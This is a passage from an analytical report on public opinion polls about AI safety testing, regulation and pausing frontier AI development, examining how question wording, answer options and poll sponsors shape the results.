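| Ban on deepfakes | 86% | 5% | +81 |
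| Global watchdog to regulate AI | 78% | 8% | +70 |
| Compulsory registration of large training runs | 74% | 8% | +66 |
| Regulating the creation of models, not just their use | 71% | 9% | +62 |
| Limits on models that we don't currently understand | 69% | 11% | +58 |
| Slowing the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% | +33 |

A further 60% supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI.

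None of these policies is a testing requirement, so support for the watchdog has to stand in for support for testing. It is an imperfect substitute, because respondents had to imagine whether a watchdog would test models, license companies or order them to stop. The word "global" doesn't seem to have put many people off, since 81% of people who had voted to leave the European Union backed the watchdog, compared with 85% of those who had voted to remain.

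Net support was +70 for the watchdog (78% in favour, 8% against) and +33 for slowing (57% in favour, 24% against), a gap of 37 points. Lower support accounts for 21 of those points and higher opposition for the other 16, so comparing only the percentages in favour misses nearly half the gap. Chance can't explain a gap this large. Even with only 1,000 respondents answering both questions, the margin of error on the 21-point difference in support would be at most 5 points.

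Three times as many voters opposed slowing (24%) as opposed the watchdog (8%). At least 16% therefore opposed slowing but not the watchdog, which is at least two-thirds of slowing's opponents. These people fit Simperl's description of a public that wants developers to do AI better, but they are a minority. Slowing had more than twice as many supporters as opponents, and at least 35% of voters backed both slowing and the watchdog (78 + 57 − 100).

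ControlAI, which paid for the poll, campaigns against superintelligence and would have gained from a high figure for slowing. Slowing still came last among these six policies, which makes the order of the results more believable. But this is no reason to put more trust in the level of support, since friendly wording could have raised every figure in the table.

Slowing had much more support when the question was about superhuman AI. ControlAI reports that 74% of the same voters agreed that public policy should aim to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, the same share as wanted companies to register training runs. At least 17% of the sample therefore accepted this aim but did not support slowing the increase in AI capabilities, although it is hard to see how a government could achieve the aim without eventually slowing that increase. Perhaps "superhuman" made people think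 of something dangerous, while "AI capabilities" made them think of useful tools. People also find it easier to endorse an aim than a measure for achieving it.

### Testing and a ban in January 2025

YouGov ran another poll for ControlAI, of 2,344 adults, on 16–17 January 2025. It found that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% wanted to outlaw the development of smarter-than-human AI (Perrigo, *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, TIME, 2025). Asked directly about testing, 82% supported mandatory tests of advanced models by the AI Safety Institute, a British government body that at the time could examine models but not order a company to change or withhold one (ControlAI, *2025 Poll Results*, 2025).

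Testing was 22 points more popular than the ban. ControlAI also reports that 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence", only 9 points fewer than supported testing. That phrase is the group's summary and could mean either a slower pace or a complete stop, so the 73% may not measure support for slowing alone. But it is consistent with the 2023 result, when slowing progress towards superhuman AI was also nearly as popular as the most popular rules. ControlAI's summary gives no figures for opposition, so net support cannot be compared.

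Most people supported legal bans on some kinds of AI. 75% wanted to ban AI that can escape from the environment its developers keep it in, and 63% wanted to ban AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful. Support seems to depend on how obviously bad the banned AI is. Hardly anyone can see a use for an AI that escapes, but an AI cleverer than a human might also cure diseases.

Many of the people who supported the proof law must have supported the ban as well. Only 13% of the sample did not back the law. Even if every one of them supported the ban, they would account for just 13 of its 60 points, and the other 47 would have to come from people who backed both:

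87 + 60 − 100 = 47.

The overlap can't exceed 60%, the share who supported the ban. So between 47% and 60% of British adults wanted both measures, and between 27% and 40% wanted the law without the ban. Of those who supported the law, between 54% and 69% also supported the ban. The overlap is probably nearer 60% than 47%, because few people who think an AI system too dangerous to build would object to a safety law.

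Mandatory testing was more popular than a halt to the quick development of superintelligence, but most British adults wanted both. Since 82% wanted testing and 73% wanted the halt, at least 55% wanted both (82 + 73 − 100). The margin of error on that minimum is about 3.4 points, so even the low end of the range is above half.

### British polls with other clients

*What does the public think about AI? UK, 2024* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 68% of British adults wanted an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety and security. The same share wanted companies to disclose details of their models, including their safety testing. Fewer, 40%, wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, while 35% wanted to keep the pace about the same and 10% wanted to accelerate it. Public First, which later ran Politico's six-country poll, conducted the survey in 2024. No campaign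 for a pause was involved, and the foreword came from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank.

This 28-point gap is wider than ControlAI's and, if anything, understates the difference, because the 68% counts only people who wanted the monitoring body immediately. Respondents could also say that a policy wasn't necessary now but might be later. But some of the gap must come from the question about pace, which let people choose the present speed instead of making them support or oppose a slowdown.

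The middle answer also makes net support hard to calculate. Slowing leads accelerating by 30 points, but people who are content with the present pace presumably don't want a slowdown. If they count as opponents, 40% support slowing and 45% oppose it.

An outright ban on new AI research was far less popular, with 17% wanting one immediately and 40% calling it a bad idea. It was the only policy on the list that more people rejected than wanted immediately, although around half were open to it at some point. Such a ban would also stop AI research on cancer diagnosis and translation, so these answers are a poor guide to opinion on pausing frontier models.

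In the most recent of these British surveys, for *UK Compass*, 85% wanted stronger safety laws and 65% thought AI was developing too fast, so at least half of the sample must have held both opinions. The survey's six policy trade-offs covered independent oversight, digital sovereignty, copyright, child safety, digital ID and access to health data. None of them let respondents ask for AI development to stop, although a related publication, *UK AI Compass*, concludes that the country "isn't asking anyone to stop".

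Rules were more popular than slowing in every British poll that included both, usually by 20 points or more when the question was about slowing AI in general. The pollsters used different questions and their clients had different aims, so rules probably are more popular. The size of the gap depends a good deal on what "slowing" and "testing" meant in each question.

### Testing on its own

Just before the 2023 summit, the British government paid for a much wider survey, published as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023). On 9–13 October, the polling company Deltapoll interviewed 1,090 to 1,164 adults online in each of nine countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The share who agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI for safety ranged from 59% in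 Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. Support for having a government-backed safety institute do the testing ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy.

In Britain, 62% supported the institute, 14 points fewer than wanted independent experts to do the tests. Naming a government body evidently reduced support, which is unsurprising given that *UK Compass* found two years later that 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. Five days after Deltapoll finished, YouGov found that 57% of British voters favoured slowing. That is 19 points below support for testing by independent experts but only 5 below support for testing by a government institute, and two companies' polls can easily differ by 5 points even if public opinion is the same.

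People who are hopeful about AI appear to like testing as much as people who fear it. Singapore tied for the highest support for expert testing, and Italy had the highest support for an institute. In both countries, more people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks than thought the opposite. The Japanese leaned towards the risks, yet gave both kinds of testing the least support. This broad appeal may be why testing does so well. Optimists can expect a good product to pass a test, but they have little reason to want it delayed.

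The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reports no question about slowing, so any comparison outside Britain has to use another poll. Five of the nine countries it covered were also in Public First's survey of September 2026. In all five, at least 59% wanted expert testing in 2023, and at most 50.8% wanted a pause in 2026. Support for testing was higher by at least 8 points in each country and by at least 25 in Britain. The comparison is rough because the polls were three years apart and people's tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised support for testing.

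ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023) reports a YouGov survey of the European Union's four most populous countries, with between 1,052 and 1,136 adults in each of Germany, France, Italy and Spain. The survey took place in November 2023, while the French and German governments were trying to keep foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other companies build products) out of the EU's AI Act. More than two-thirds in every country, and 78% in Spain, agreed that the Act should make developers of foundation models prove that their models are safe. Support for registering large training runs was a little lower, from 63% in France to 68% in Germany.

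The published results again include no question about slowing. The survey was about who should be responsible for AI. Over 80% wanted the Act to hold developers at least partly responsible for harm, and at most 6% wanted to place legal responsibility on distributors alone. A respondent who had just been thinking about blame could easily have taken "prove that their models are safe" to mean that the developer rather than the customer should do the checking.

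Support for oversight therefore extends well beyond Britain, and Australians favour independent audits too. But these surveys can't show whether people prefer oversight to a slowdown, and we learn less from a proposal's popularity when the proposal is mild. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Survey Results*, found that 92% of people in ten European countries agreed that AI "requires careful management", a statement that the head of an AI company and a member of PauseAI could both accept. They acknowledged that the question invites agreement.

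### What people may mean by "until it is proved safe"

The most popular proposal in ControlAI's 2025 summary, a requirement to prove safety, is hard to classify as either safety testing or slowing. It sounds like testing, but if nobody can prove safety, it works as a conditional pause, at least for new products.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, got an even higher figure in late 2025. In its poll of 1,928 UK adults, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products and services "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down", and 82% supported mandatory safety testing (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*).

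Most people know rules like this from medicines and cars. The manufacturer runs trials, a regulator checks the results, and the product is either sold or sent back for changes. A respondent who has that process in mind expects a competent company to pass, perhaps after some months. Parker, an associate director at the institute, sees the requirement this way and argues that making AI "safe before sale" is the faster route to public confidence and wider use. In the institute's 2024 survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. On this reading, the 89% want to use AI once someone has checked it.

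Commenting on the 2025 poll, Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that we should not pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe". That condition depends on scientific knowledge we don't yet have, so no company could meet it by making a better product. All of them would have to wait until researchers found a method.

How long they would wait depends on what counts as proof. Suppose a developer puts a model through n independent trials and it never does anything dangerous. If its true rate of dangerous behaviour is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, which is roughly

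p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a regulator could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million. These figures hold only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same way when it is being watched. Companies can pass a test set at one in a thousand, but no number of trials can make it certain that a system will never escape human control, so a regulator who requires that certainty has imposed a pause.

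The effect also depends on whether the rule applies before release or before development, and the published descriptions of these polls differ on this. Perrigo describes the 87% as support for proof before release, while ControlAI describes it as support for "a safety regime for AI development". The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about rolling out products and services, and ControlAI doesn't specify a stage in its account of its European poll.

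A result from 2023 suggests that many respondents don't think through what such a rule would do. 69% of British voters wanted limits on AI models that we don't currently understand, and 11% were against. As ControlAI points out, even the scientists who build today's models often can't explain how they work, so the limits would already apply to many products in use. Such limits, taken literally, could go further than slowing the growth of capabilities, which 24% of the same voters opposed. Most voters probably took them to be a sensible precaution. The phrase "until it is proved safe" may be popular partly for the same reason.

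The Ada Lovelace Institute's question is some evidence on the other side, because it mentioned the delay and still got more agreement than mandatory testing did. At least 7% of the sample agreed with holding products back but did not support compulsory tests, although it is hard to see how anyone would prove safety without them. This suggests that the form of the questions affected the answers. The phrase "slows things down" also suggests a temporary delay, which a respondent could accept while still objecting to an indefinite halt.

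### Questions that would separate the two readings

To find out which reading people have in mind, a pollster would have to tell them that the proof may not come. The pollster could then ask those who support a proof requirement follow-up questions like these invented ones.

| Follow-up question | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| "Suppose experts agree that nobody can yet prove these systems safe. Should companies wait, or release them after the best tests available?" | Whether support for proof extends to a conditional pause |
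| "Should companies have to provide the proof before they build a system, or before they sell it?" | Whether people want to stop development or only sales |
| "If nobody had found a way to prove safety after ten years, should the rule stay in force?" | Whether people accept a halt of unknown length |

Pollsters should also ask the same respondents whether they support or oppose ordinary testing and a general slowdown, as two questions in random order with the same answer options.

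The proof law has the support of 87% of adults. If at least 58% of those supporters chose to wait, a conditional pause on release would have majority support among all adults. If only a third did, the pause would have 29% support, and the law's popularity would come mainly from people who want testing.

The closest comparison comes from Germany. In ControlAI's 2023 poll, more than two-thirds of Germans wanted developers to prove safety. Almost as many, 64%, supported a temporary halt in case of serious expert doubt when YouGov asked in September 2026. Many Germans who want proof would apparently accept a halt if the proof were missing. But YouGov asked only about a temporary halt, and waiting for proof could take much longer than "temporary" suggests.

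## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Sceptics argue that few people have a settled opinion on frontier AI, and that those who have never thought about it follow hints in the question's wording, such as a mention of experts or of a danger. If they are right, YouGov's finding that 64% of Germans backed a temporary halt reflects the wording of its question more than what Germans want.

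### Why opinions on frontier AI may be thin

Only 9% of Australians have heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan, according to Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026). In the research for Minderoo's *AI attitudes report August 2025* (2025), respondents typically couldn't say what kind of regulation they wanted. The suggestions Minderoo lists include privacy protections, labels on AI-generated material and limits on children's use of AI, but not slowing AI development.

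British voters seem less hesitant. When YouGov asked them in October 2023 about compulsory registration of large training runs, only 18% said they didn't know. ControlAI took this as a sign of strong support, since so many people backed a technical proposal when they could have said "don't know". A sceptic would say that few voters can have known what a training run was, so many of the 82% who took a side probably gave what researchers call pseudo-opinions, answers made up on the spot.

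YouGov has shown in Britain how much a question's wording can change people's answers on a subject they rarely think about. It randomly split a sample into three groups and asked each group one question about the European Convention on Human Rights.

| Wording | Leave | Stay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: leave, to control who enters the country | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Neutral: withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% | 32% |
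| Agree or disagree: remain, to protect everyone's rights | 21% | 61% | 18% |

Net support for leaving ranged from −3 to −40 depending on the wording, a difference of 37 points. Far fewer people took no side when the question contained an argument, so some people seem to have formed an opinion from the argument. If views on pausing AI are held as weakly, one-sided wording should shift them about as much.

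### Three versions of the six-month pause

On 3 April 2023, days after the open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Of those asked, 69% were in favour and 13% against. After some criticism on social media, YouGov ran an experiment on 7–11 April in which it randomly gave each of 1,000 American citizens one of three versions of the question.

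| Version | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 57% | 22% | +35 |
| Technology leaders and their fears | 61% | 19% | +42 |
| Leaders' fears and critics' reply | 60% | 20% | +40 |

Other accounts of this test put support at 58% for the version with no context. Citing the leaders and their fears raised support by 4 points. Adding the critics' argument, that the letter threatened research with enormous social and economic benefits, lowered it by 1 point.

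This experiment assigned the versions at random, so it is the clearest evidence on how wording affects answers to a pause question, but it was small, with about 333 people per version. The 7-point difference in net support between the first two versions has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 19 points. An effect of 19 points would still be only about half the swing in the Convention experiment.

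That comparison isn't quite fair. In the American experiment, YouGov changed only the introduction and kept the proposal for a pause the same, while two of its Convention questions contained opposite proposals. Everyone in the American experiment had also just answered questions about whether AI might end the human race. Even respondents who saw the version with no context therefore already had extinction in mind, and may have been alarmed without any mention of technology leaders.

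Wording accounts for about 4 of the 12 points between the original 69% and the 57%, which come from different samples. The same words that got 69% on 3 April got 61% a few days later. That 8-point fall is more than chance would explain, as the margin of error is about 5 points. It must come from other differences between the polls, such as who took part, what YouGov asked beforehand, and how fresh the letter was in people's minds.

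### When opposing experts appear

In the same month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about the pause. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and briefly described the opposing view of "other technology leaders". Of those surveyed, 51% were in favour, 25% were against, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

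Support in the Rethink Priorities survey was 9 points lower than for YouGov's two-sided version. Mentioning disagreement among technology leaders may have lowered support more than mentioning unnamed "critics", as YouGov did, because respondents could no longer assume that the people who understand AI want a pause. But Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer and recruited its respondents from Prolific, an online pool of survey participants, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the opposing experts.

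Different samples can give quite different results even when the wording hardly changes. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 55% in favour and 41% against. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question three months later and found 70% in favour and 21% against. Support differed by 15 points between these two polls, so a 9-point gap between YouGov and Rethink Priorities is weak evidence of a wording effect.

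A harder test of support for a pause is to give respondents only the case against it. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) did this in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. In May–July 2023, they asked 1,099 American adults YouGov's original question and a version that mentioned only the critics and the benefits they expected from AI. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) report 69% support with the original wording and 66% with the critics' version. The same people appear to have answered both, and some may have wanted to be consistent, but the 3-point drop is still smaller than a sceptic would have expected.

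### Naming a danger

YouGov's April poll suggests that people report more concern when a pollster names a danger. Early in the poll, 43% of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When asked later about particular causes, 46% were concerned that AI would bring it about, and 66% that nuclear weapons would. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending, so at least 23% of respondents gave inconsistent answers, probably because they hadn't thought of nuclear war until YouGov mentioned it.

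Naming a danger can make people report more fear, but it is less clear that it increases support for a pause. YouGov's experiment introduced the technology leaders and their fears in the same wording, so their effects can't be separated, and together they raised support by only 4 points.

### Middle answers and "don't know"

The answer options can affect results far more than the question's introduction. In Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright*, support for strict AI rules among the same Australians was 36% when the options included a balanced approach and 69% when they didn't. In Britain, support for slowing AI was 57% in ControlAI's poll and 40% in Public First's, which also offered the current pace as an option. The British comparison is weaker evidence because the polls were conducted months apart for different clients.

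People who choose a middle option may still have a clear opinion. An Australian might prefer balanced rules but choose strict rules over minimal ones. Depending on whether the question offers the middle option, a campaigner could honestly report that 69% want strict rules, or an industry group that only 36% do.

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, by Pauketat and colleagues, shows a similar effect. 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% weren't sure. Yet 71% agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI development.

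Part of this gap arises because the 71% is a share of people who gave an opinion, while the 49% is a share of all respondents. Leaving out the unsure raises the 49% to about 60%. If a fifth of the sample had no opinion on regulation, counting them would lower the 71% to about 57%.

### Agreeing with both sides

Acquiescence is easiest to measure when a pollster puts a statement and its opposite to the same people, as Pauketat and colleagues did. Among those with an opinion, 71% agreed that they supported regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed that they opposed it. These add up to 108%, so at least about 8% agreed with both statements.

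Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, give average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 4 is the midpoint. The average was 4.90 for the statement in favour and 3.40 for the statement against. Suppose acquiescence adds the same amount, a, to both averages, and s is how far people truly lean towards slowing. Then

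s + a = 4.90 − 4 = 0.90

−s + a = 3.40 − 4 = −0.60,

which gives a = 0.15 and s = 0.75. Acquiescence accounts for about a sixth of the apparent lean towards slowing, and the rest remains.

In another British experiment, YouGov found that 22% to 24% agreed that the government wasn't doing enough to help Ukraine. Only 17% said it was doing "too little" when they could also choose "too much" or "about the right amount". This gap of 5 to 7 points includes the effect of offering a middle answer, so the tendency to agree with statements may have a smaller effect on its own. The agree-or-disagree format doesn't always reduce opposition. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* describes an American survey in which 26% disagreed with a proposal, while 22% opposed it when the choice was support or oppose.

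Careless respondents make acquiescence worse, and *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* warns that attention checks don't fully solve the problem.

The best evidence that people have real opinions about slowing AI is the consistency of their answers to related questions. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans who trusted AI systems were less likely to support bans on advanced AI, with a correlation of −0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. Respondents expressed both trust and support for bans by agreeing with statements, so if they had just agreed with everything, the correlation would have been positive. Seeing AI as risky correlated more strongly with supporting bans, at 0.64, but a tendency to agree with any statement would have raised that figure.

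### How long, and what would stop

No pollster appears to have published an experiment that varies only the length of a pause, but American results suggest that a pause's length and purpose affect people's answers.

| Proposal | Year | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 2023 | 49% | 25% |
| Six-month pause, no context | 2023 | 57% | 22% |
| Temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 2025 | 67% | 16% |

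The top figure comes from a list by the research group AI Impacts, and the bottom one from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). The most popular of these pauses has no fixed end, so people don't seem to insist on a short one. They may like a pause that has a clear purpose, or a condition that sounds easy to meet. Verasight also began its question by saying that "some experts" had proposed the pause, and ran its poll more than two years after YouGov's.

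The University of Queensland's *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* reports that two-thirds of Australians would support a six-month pause "to allow regulators to catch up". Someone who answers yes may mainly want better regulators. The phrase also gives respondents a reason to support the pause, because it assumes that regulators are behind.

Changing what a policy would stop has an even larger effect. In ControlAI's 2023 poll, preventing AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities was 14 points more popular than a treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI. The AI Policy Institute found a similar gap in the United States, where respondents supported such a treaty by 49% to 20% and supported preventing AI from "quickly" reaching superhuman capabilities by 70% to 14%. A policy against reaching them "quickly" could still allow superhuman AI later, whereas the treaty would ban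 it permanently.

Support is far lower for stopping AI research in general. *What does the public think about AI? UK, 2023* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports a Public First survey of 2,000 adults in which 20% thought banning new AI research was a good idea and 42% wanted the government to fund more AI research.

Even the way a question describes AI can affect the answers. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities found 48%. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's phrase made people think of frightening machines, but its own survey also offered more answers between the extremes, which may explain some of the gap.

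### The results outside the United States

There appears to be no split-sample test of a pause question from outside the United States. The closest is in *UK Compass*, which tested arguments for regulating AI. Only the promise to rein in billionaires' power over technology appealed to both Green voters and voters for the right-wing party Reform UK. That result shows which argument people prefer, but not whether it would change their minds about a pause. We therefore have to rely on American experiments, and on British ones about other subjects, to judge how much wording affects the results below.

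| Kind of question | Country and date | Commissioner | Wording feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Britain, December 2025 | *UK Compass* | No policy proposed | 65% too fast |
| Pace | Australia, January 2026 | Minderoo | Introduction of AI, not its development | 63% too fast |
| Slowing | Britain, October 2023 | ControlAI | For or against | 57% for, 24% against |
| Slowing | Britain, 2024 | Public First | Present pace offered | 40% slower, 35% same, 10% faster |
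| Slowing or halting | Britain, January 2025 | ControlAI | Quick development of superintelligence | 73% for |
| Slowing or pause | France | CeSIA | Two demands combined | 42% for |
| Time-limited pause | Australia, 2024 | University of Queensland | Six months, with a purpose | About 67% for |
| Pause of unstated length | Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, September 2026 | Politico | A reason for each side | 45–51% for |
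| Conditional pause | Germany, September 2026 | Süddeutsche Zeitung | Only if experts have serious doubts | 64% for, 20% against |
| Ban | Britain, March 2023 | Public First | All new AI research | 20% for |
| Ban | Britain, October 2023 | ControlAI | Treaty on smarter-than-human AI | 60% for |
| Regulation at the cost of speed | Seven EU countries, autumn 2025 | YouGov | A drawback on each side | 55–73% for, 11–20% against |
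| Regulation at the cost of speed | Britain, April 2026 | King's College London | Delay named | 66% for |
| Regulation at the cost of speed | Australia, January 2026 | Minderoo | Balanced option offered | 36% strict, 53% balanced, 5% minimal |
| Safety testing | Eight countries, October 2023 | British government (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation) | Tests by independent experts | 59–76% for |
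| Safety testing | Britain, January 2025 | ControlAI | Proof of safety | 87% for |
| Safety testing | Britain, late 2025 | Ada Lovelace Institute | Proof of safety, delay named | 89% for |

Support for slowing, pausing or banning AI ranges from 20% to 73%. Both figures come from Britain, so differences between countries can't be the main reason for the spread. Introductions that cite experts or give arguments can't be the main reason either, if they have as little effect elsewhere as they did in the American tests. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, might account for another 5 to 7 points.

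Most of the spread in results probably comes from what the policy would stop and which answers people could choose. Both are differences in wording, but they don't support the sceptics equally. A person can want to stop superintelligence but continue research on cancer diagnosis, so the difference between 73% and 20% can reflect what people actually think. The sceptics' case depends on wording changes that leave the proposal the same, and those had small effects in the pause experiments.

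Wording still has political consequences. Prospect's *What do you think* describes British polls on the television licence fee, in which people called it good value by two to one or bad value by two to one, depending on the question. Ministers who wanted to freeze the fee benefited because public debate was about the annual cost, which sounds high, rather than the daily cost. In a debate about pausing AI, opponents would presumably talk about lost medicines and Chinese competition, which most of these questions leave out.

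### Whether the client makes a difference

Polls for campaigners don't consistently show more support for slowing AI than other polls do, which suggests that clients can't get whatever answer they want. In Britain, ControlAI found 57% support for slowing AI, compared with Public First's 40%. But in France, CeSIA, which campaigns on AI safety, found 42% support for a sharp slowdown or a pause, while Politico found 48% for a pause alone. In the United States, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found 49% support for a legally enforced pause, which is lower than YouGov found in its own polls.

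The highest British figure on safety testing comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. The polls in each of these pairs asked different questions, so we can't separate the client's influence from the effect of the wording.

Poll sponsors sometimes publish results that don't support their position. The Tony Blair Institute, which urges the British government to convince people of AI's benefits, commissioned a poll of more than 3,700 adults in which 38% saw AI as an economic risk and 20% as an opportunity (Milmo (2025), in *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank*). It is unknown whether polls commissioned by AI companies get different answers about a pause, since none of the results in the table comes from an AI company. These companies do commission large surveys, such as the one Ipsos (2026) conducted for Google among roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries.

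The choice of question seems to matter more than who pays for the poll. ControlAI asked about a series of restrictions, including bans, and found majorities for them. King's College London and Minderoo asked about rules and found majorities for them, but did not report any option to halt development. Prospect notes that clients often commission YouGov to ask stark questions that will make bold headlines. A client can also get a bold headline without misleading wording, by leaving out a question whose answer would undercut it.

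### What survives every wording

Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least 24 points in all the American versions of the pause question above that give figures for both. Supporters also led in most results from other countries, though by less in some of Politico's. About two-thirds of Americans favoured a pause even in the critics' version, which gave only the case against one.

Respondents also preferred caution when the survey design kept them from agreeing with everything. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and required them to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

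Proposals that put safety first were 12 points more likely to win, which means they won about 56% of the time and their rivals 44%. That understates the preference, because in some pairs both proposals had the same aim. If the researchers assigned aims at random and in equal numbers, this happened in half the pairs, where a safety-first proposal won half the time. Writing x for its chance of winning against an innovation-first proposal,

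0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5x = 0.56,

so x = 0.62. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States.

The same respondents also rated each proposal separately, and even the less popular features scored above the midpoint on average. A campaigner for innovation-first rules could have cited these ratings alone as evidence of public support. The 62% to 38% lead is modest, much smaller than the 78% to 8% lead YouGov found in Britain for regulation over free development. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about the aims of regulation and did not offer a pause as an option.

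Majority support for slowing or pausing AI depends on the wording of the question. In Britain, the majority disappeared when people could choose to keep the present pace. Politico's poll found no clear majority for a pause in any country when the question gave a reason for each side. The share who want AI to go faster is small and varies less, at 10% in Public First's British survey and 8% in CeSIA's French one.

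## How much delay people accept when costs and rivals are named

Most of the polls described so far did not specify what a slowdown would achieve or what its drawbacks would be. Two surveys included some of this information. Researchers in Australia told people how much a delay would lower the risk of catastrophe, and a large majority chose to wait ten years. Public First told people in Britain that slowing down might let China take the lead, and opinion split almost evenly.

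### Ten years for a tenfold cut in risk

Researchers at the University of Queensland ran the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) in 2024 and 2025. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the second wave, which covered 933 Australians. Of these, 80% would support a ten-year delay in developing advanced AI if it reduced the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority also supported fifty-year delays.

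For a random sample of this size, the margin of error is about 2.6 points on the 80% and about 3.2 points on a share near half. Support for a fifty-year delay would therefore have to exceed 53% to be a clear majority, and Noetel doesn't give the exact figure. But even a bare majority would mean that support fell by less than 30 points as the delay grew from ten years to fifty, an average of less than three-quarters of a point per extra year.

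The researchers compiled their technical report on 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The 80% therefore can't be a reaction to the alarming news of September 2026, which may have raised support for a pause in Politico's poll.

Some prominent advocates of a slowdown have about ten years in mind. In July 2026 the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read essay on how superintelligence might arrive, published a plan for slowing the race towards it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that development would take "maybe a decade or so" under the plan, instead of a single year. Spreading development over ten years isn't quite the same as postponing it for ten, but a politician who adopted the plan would be asking for roughly the delay that most SARA respondents accepted.

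The first wave of SARA covered 1,141 adults in January and February 2024. The researchers recruited them from an online panel, set quotas for gender, age and state, and adjusted the results to match the census. Funding came from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, part of a movement that regards AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems.

In that wave, about two-thirds of Australians supported a six-month pause. A year later, even more supported a delay twenty times as long. Support for delay may have grown in between, but the delay in the 2025 question would also have greatly reduced risk, whereas the earlier pause would only have let regulators catch up. People seem to care more about what a delay achieves than about how long it lasts.

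Most of the other questions in the 2024 wave named no cost, so the answers to them are weak evidence of how much delay Australians would accept. The University of Queensland researchers found, for example, that 80% of Australians thought preventing catastrophic risks from AI should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, and that 86% supported a new regulator similar to the one for medicines.

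A more demanding question asked respondents to pick three aims for the government from a list. Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes came first, ahead of bringing the benefits of AI to everyone. At least a quarter chose mandatory safety audits before release. That figure doesn't measure support for audits, because someone who favours them may still think three other aims matter more.

### What respondents had to take for granted

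Respondents to the ten-year question had to assume three things that people disagree about in real life: that the risk is 5%, that a delay would cut it to a tenth, and that the delay would really happen. Their answers therefore show what they would trade if these assumptions were true, not whether they believe them.

The 5% is within the range given by forecasters Noetel cites, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. There is much less evidence for the tenfold reduction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the July plan, argues that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence poses. That is a good reason to expect the risk to fall, but we can't infer from it how much it would fall.

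Many Australians may not accept even the 5% risk figure. Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company, surveyed 1,413 adults by text message in October 2025. Asked whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, 75% said no. If SARA's respondents held similar views, at least 55% of them both supported the ten-year delay and saw no such risk (80 + 75 − 100). These views are compatible, because a catastrophe can fall well short of extinction, and a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might reasonably answer no. A campaigner who quotes the 80% without the risk figures overstates what the researchers found.

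Other people may think 5% is too low. In Public First's 2024 British poll, Dupont and colleagues found that 24% saw a more than 10% chance of a superintelligence causing human extinction within 100 years.

How good a bargain the delay is also depends on what someone expects advanced AI to do for them. Take a person with forty years left to live who cares only about their own life, and who assumes that a catastrophe, if it comes, will kill them as soon as advanced AI arrives. Let a year with advanced AI be worth x years without it. The options are then worth

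no delay: 0.95 × 40x = 38x

ten-year delay: 10 + 0.995 × 30x = 10 + 29.85x

fifty-year delay: 40.

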